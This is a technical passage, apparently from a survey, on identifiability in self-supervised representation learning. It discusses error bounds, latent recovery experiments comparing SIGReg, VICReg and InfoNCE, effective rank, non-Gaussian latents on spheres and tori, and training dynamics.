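Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so Klindt and colleagues derived a bound on the error. Let δ be the amount by which the distance between partners exceeds its minimum for the given total variance, and let ε measure how far the covariance matrix is from the identity. For embeddings with mean zero, some rotation or reflection Q then satisfies

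E‖u(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², with D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

The denominator comes from the gap between ρ and ρ². Each unit of nonlinear variance adds at least 2(ρ − ρ²) to the loss, so a small δ allows little nonlinear variance. With ρ = 0.95, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 0.13, which is under 2% of the total variance of eight latent factors.

In practice, ε was easy to reduce and δ was the main obstacle. When SIGReg made up half of the loss, the covariance matrix came very close to the identity, but linear recovery of the latents was near zero. The network had learned to spread out its outputs without relating them to the latents.

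### Recovery with thousands of latents

Klindt and colleagues tested three losses, without a projector, on data that a random invertible network generated from up to 4,096 latent factors. The encoder had the same structure as the generator's inverse, so it could represent that inverse. The table gives the R² of a linear map to the latents from the trained encoder's output and, for comparison, from the raw data, using batches of 256.

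| Latents | Raw data | SIGReg | VICReg | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.781 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| 16 | 0.734 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 128 | 0.739 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.567 |
| 2,048 | 0.768 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.727 |
| 4,096 | 0.768 | 0.663 | 0.652 | 0.727 |

SIGReg and VICReg recovered the latents almost perfectly up to 2,048 dimensions. Both failed at 4,096, but raising the batch size to 1,024 restored SIGReg's R² to 0.999. Klindt and colleagues say the methods failed because a batch of 256 embeddings can't span 4,096 dimensions. This can't be the full explanation, because a batch of 256 can't span 2,048 dimensions either.

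With 128 or more latents, InfoNCE did worse than a linear map from the raw data. This version of the loss measures similarity by exp(−distance²), with the same scale for any number of latents. At the correct solution with 128 latents and ρ = 0.95, the squared distance is about 13 between partners and about 256 between unrelated embeddings. Picking the partner is so easy that the loss is practically zero long before the embedding is correct, and the network stops learning. Rusak and colleagues had seen a similar effect when partners were much closer than any negative. Klindt and colleagues expect adjusting the scale to fix the problem, so these results don't show a general weakness of InfoNCE.

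### Robot arms and photographs

The next test used images of a simulated robot arm, with the angles of its two joints as the latents. When Klindt and colleagues drew the angles from the Gaussian model, a linear map recovered them with an R² of 0.95 at the higher values of ρ. They then took pairs of frames from recordings of a trained controller moving an arm towards targets. With frames eight apart, the best spacing, R² was 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the wrist. With neighbouring frames, it was 0.71 for the shoulder and about zero for the wrist.

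The recordings violate several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of non-Gaussian latents. The wrist spent most of its time near two positions, the two joints changed at different rates, and angles wrap around after a full turn.

It also shows that SIGReg doesn't always prevent collapse in practice. Without BatchNorm, about 36% of the runs ended with zero-variance outputs, even though such outputs are far from the minimum of the loss.

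The latents of photographs are unknown, so Klindt and colleagues used ImageNet-X, a set of ImageNet photographs that people labelled for factors such as pose, background and colour. They trained linear probes to detect each factor, where chance accuracy is 50%. Averaged over the nine most common factors, LeJEPA reached 67.7%, compared with 58.9% for DINO and 62.8% for a related method, iBOT, with the same architecture and training images. A network with random weights reached 54.5%.

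These probes used different layers. For LeJEPA, they used the projector's 64-number output, the layer the theorem describes. For the other models, they used the 64 directions in which the 768-number representation varies most. Keeping only those directions may have removed useful information from DINO and iBOT. The comparison also doesn't show whether LeJEPA's representation is better or worse than its projector's output.

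### Too few or too many output coordinates

The theorem assumes that the embedding has exactly as many coordinates as the data has latents, but nobody knows how many latents photographs have. Klindt and colleagues therefore trained networks with SIGReg on data with eight latents and varied the number of output coordinates. The effective rank in the table is the participation ratio.

| Output coordinates | R² for the latents | Effective rank |
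|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.242 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.491 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 0.740 | 6.00 |
| 8 | 0.987 | 7.99 |
| 12 | 0.988 | 7.99 |
| 16 | 0.989 | 7.99 |
| 32 | 0.949 | 7.19 |
| 64 | 0.977 | 7.71 |

With two output coordinates, the network kept a two-dimensional subspace of the latents and so recovered about a quarter of their variance. According to the theory, it didn't encode all eight latents in two numbers because any linear coordinate has the highest possible correlation, ρ, while a nonlinear mixture of many latents would have a lower one. All linear coordinates are equally good, so the loss doesn't determine which subspace the network keeps. The output's effective rank was at its maximum even though about three quarters of the latents' variance was missing.

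With 12 or 16 coordinates, the network recovered every latent, but the effective rank stayed at eight. By the usual definition, half of the 16-coordinate embedding had collapsed, even though no latent was missing. Once the embedding has eight linear coordinates, any further linear coordinate must be correlated with them. A constant ninth coordinate adds nothing to the distance between partners but violates SIGReg. A nonlinear one satisfies SIGReg better but adds at least 2(1 − ρ²) to that distance, or about 0.2 at ρ = 0.95. Which one the network learns depends on the weights of the two terms and on how easily it can compute the nonlinear function.

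On a second dataset, with two latents, the network did fill the extra coordinates with nonlinear functions. With eight output coordinates, the effective rank rose to about 4, so it can be higher than the number of latents and still lower than the width of the output.

Klindt and colleagues suggest widening the output step by step and recording the largest width at which the effective rank still equals the width. This method gave the true number of latents on both datasets, but it may be harder to apply to photographs. LeJEPA's 64-coordinate embedding on ImageNet had an effective rank of about 58, which could mean either that the images have fewer than 64 latents or that training didn't reach the optimum.

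A low effective rank can also accompany a real loss of information. With 32 coordinates, some runs missed one of the eight latents, which lowered both R² and the effective rank.

### Latents on spheres and tori

Some latents can't be Gaussian in any coordinates. A viewing direction lies on a sphere, and a pair of joint angles lies on a torus, because each joint returns to its starting position after a full turn. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis et al., 2026) extends the theory to such surfaces. If the latents are uniform on a sphere, partners come from a random walk on that sphere, and the embeddings must also be uniform on a sphere, the optimum is again a rotation or reflection of the latents. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness of the Gaussian, because the coordinates of a point on a sphere aren't independent.

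The guarantee is stronger for latents on a sphere than for Gaussian latents. On a sphere in three dimensions, the best nonlinear function has correlation ρ³ instead of ρ². At ρ = 0.95, the gap between the best linear and nonlinear correlations is about 0.093, compared with 0.048 for Gaussian latents, so the same excess loss allows only about half as much nonlinear variance. This advantage shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

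Nicollier and colleagues then trained networks on rendered images, using three kinds of latents and three target distributions for the output. The table shows how well a linear map recovered the latents.

| True latents | Gaussian target | Spherical target | Toroidal target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Spherical | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Toroidal | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 |

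The matching target was best in every row, but the last entry covers only the five of ten runs that succeeded. The other five averaged 0.597. The Gaussian target was also at a disadvantage because its output had only two coordinates, while the sphere needs three and the torus four. In a test with 128-dimensional latents on a product of two spheres, giving the Gaussian target enough coordinates raised its R² from 0.75 to 0.79, still well below the matching target's 0.97.

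### When each dimension appears

All these results describe only the optimum. Lee and Lee, in *Understanding Feature Learning Dynamics in Isotropic Regularizers via BHEP Statistics*, studied the course of training by replacing SIGReg with a closely related measure whose effect on the eigenvalues they could calculate exactly. The eigenvalues first grow very quickly and then shrink towards their final value. The strongest features finish growing early, which greatly weakens the force on the remaining ones. These therefore appear much later and in steps, much like those Simon and colleagues found with other losses. SIGReg can therefore leave some dimensions unused if training stops early.

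In Klindt and colleagues' simulations, linear recovery also rose slowly at first and then jumped to its final value within a few hundred steps. The typical run passed an R² of 0.9 after 500 to 1,500 steps, and the number of steps did not rise steadily with the number of latents.

### The layer that the theorem does not cover

Like the earlier theorems, Klindt and colleagues' result describes the embedding and leaves the representation almost unconstrained. In LeJEPA's ImageNet model, SIGReg made the embedding almost isotropic, with an effective rank of about 91% of its 64 dimensions. But users discard the embedding and keep the representation, which was far from isotropic, with an effective rank of only about 8% of its 768 dimensions. Both effective ranks were close to 60, so the representation spread its variance over about as many dimensions as the embedding did.

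If the theorem's assumptions held exactly, every property that depends linearly on the latents would be as easy to read from the embedding as from any earlier layer. That leaves two possible reasons for probing the backbone instead. The assumptions may fail, for instance because augmentations change colour much more than shape and the embedding loses colour. The task may also depend nonlinearly on the latents. For example, whether a latent lies between −1 and 1 can't be read linearly from the latent itself, but it can be from a layer that also contains its square. A representation with 768 coordinates has room for such functions, unlike an embedding that is a rotation of the latents. The theorem doesn't show whether a backbone learns them, or why training it through a projector would help.
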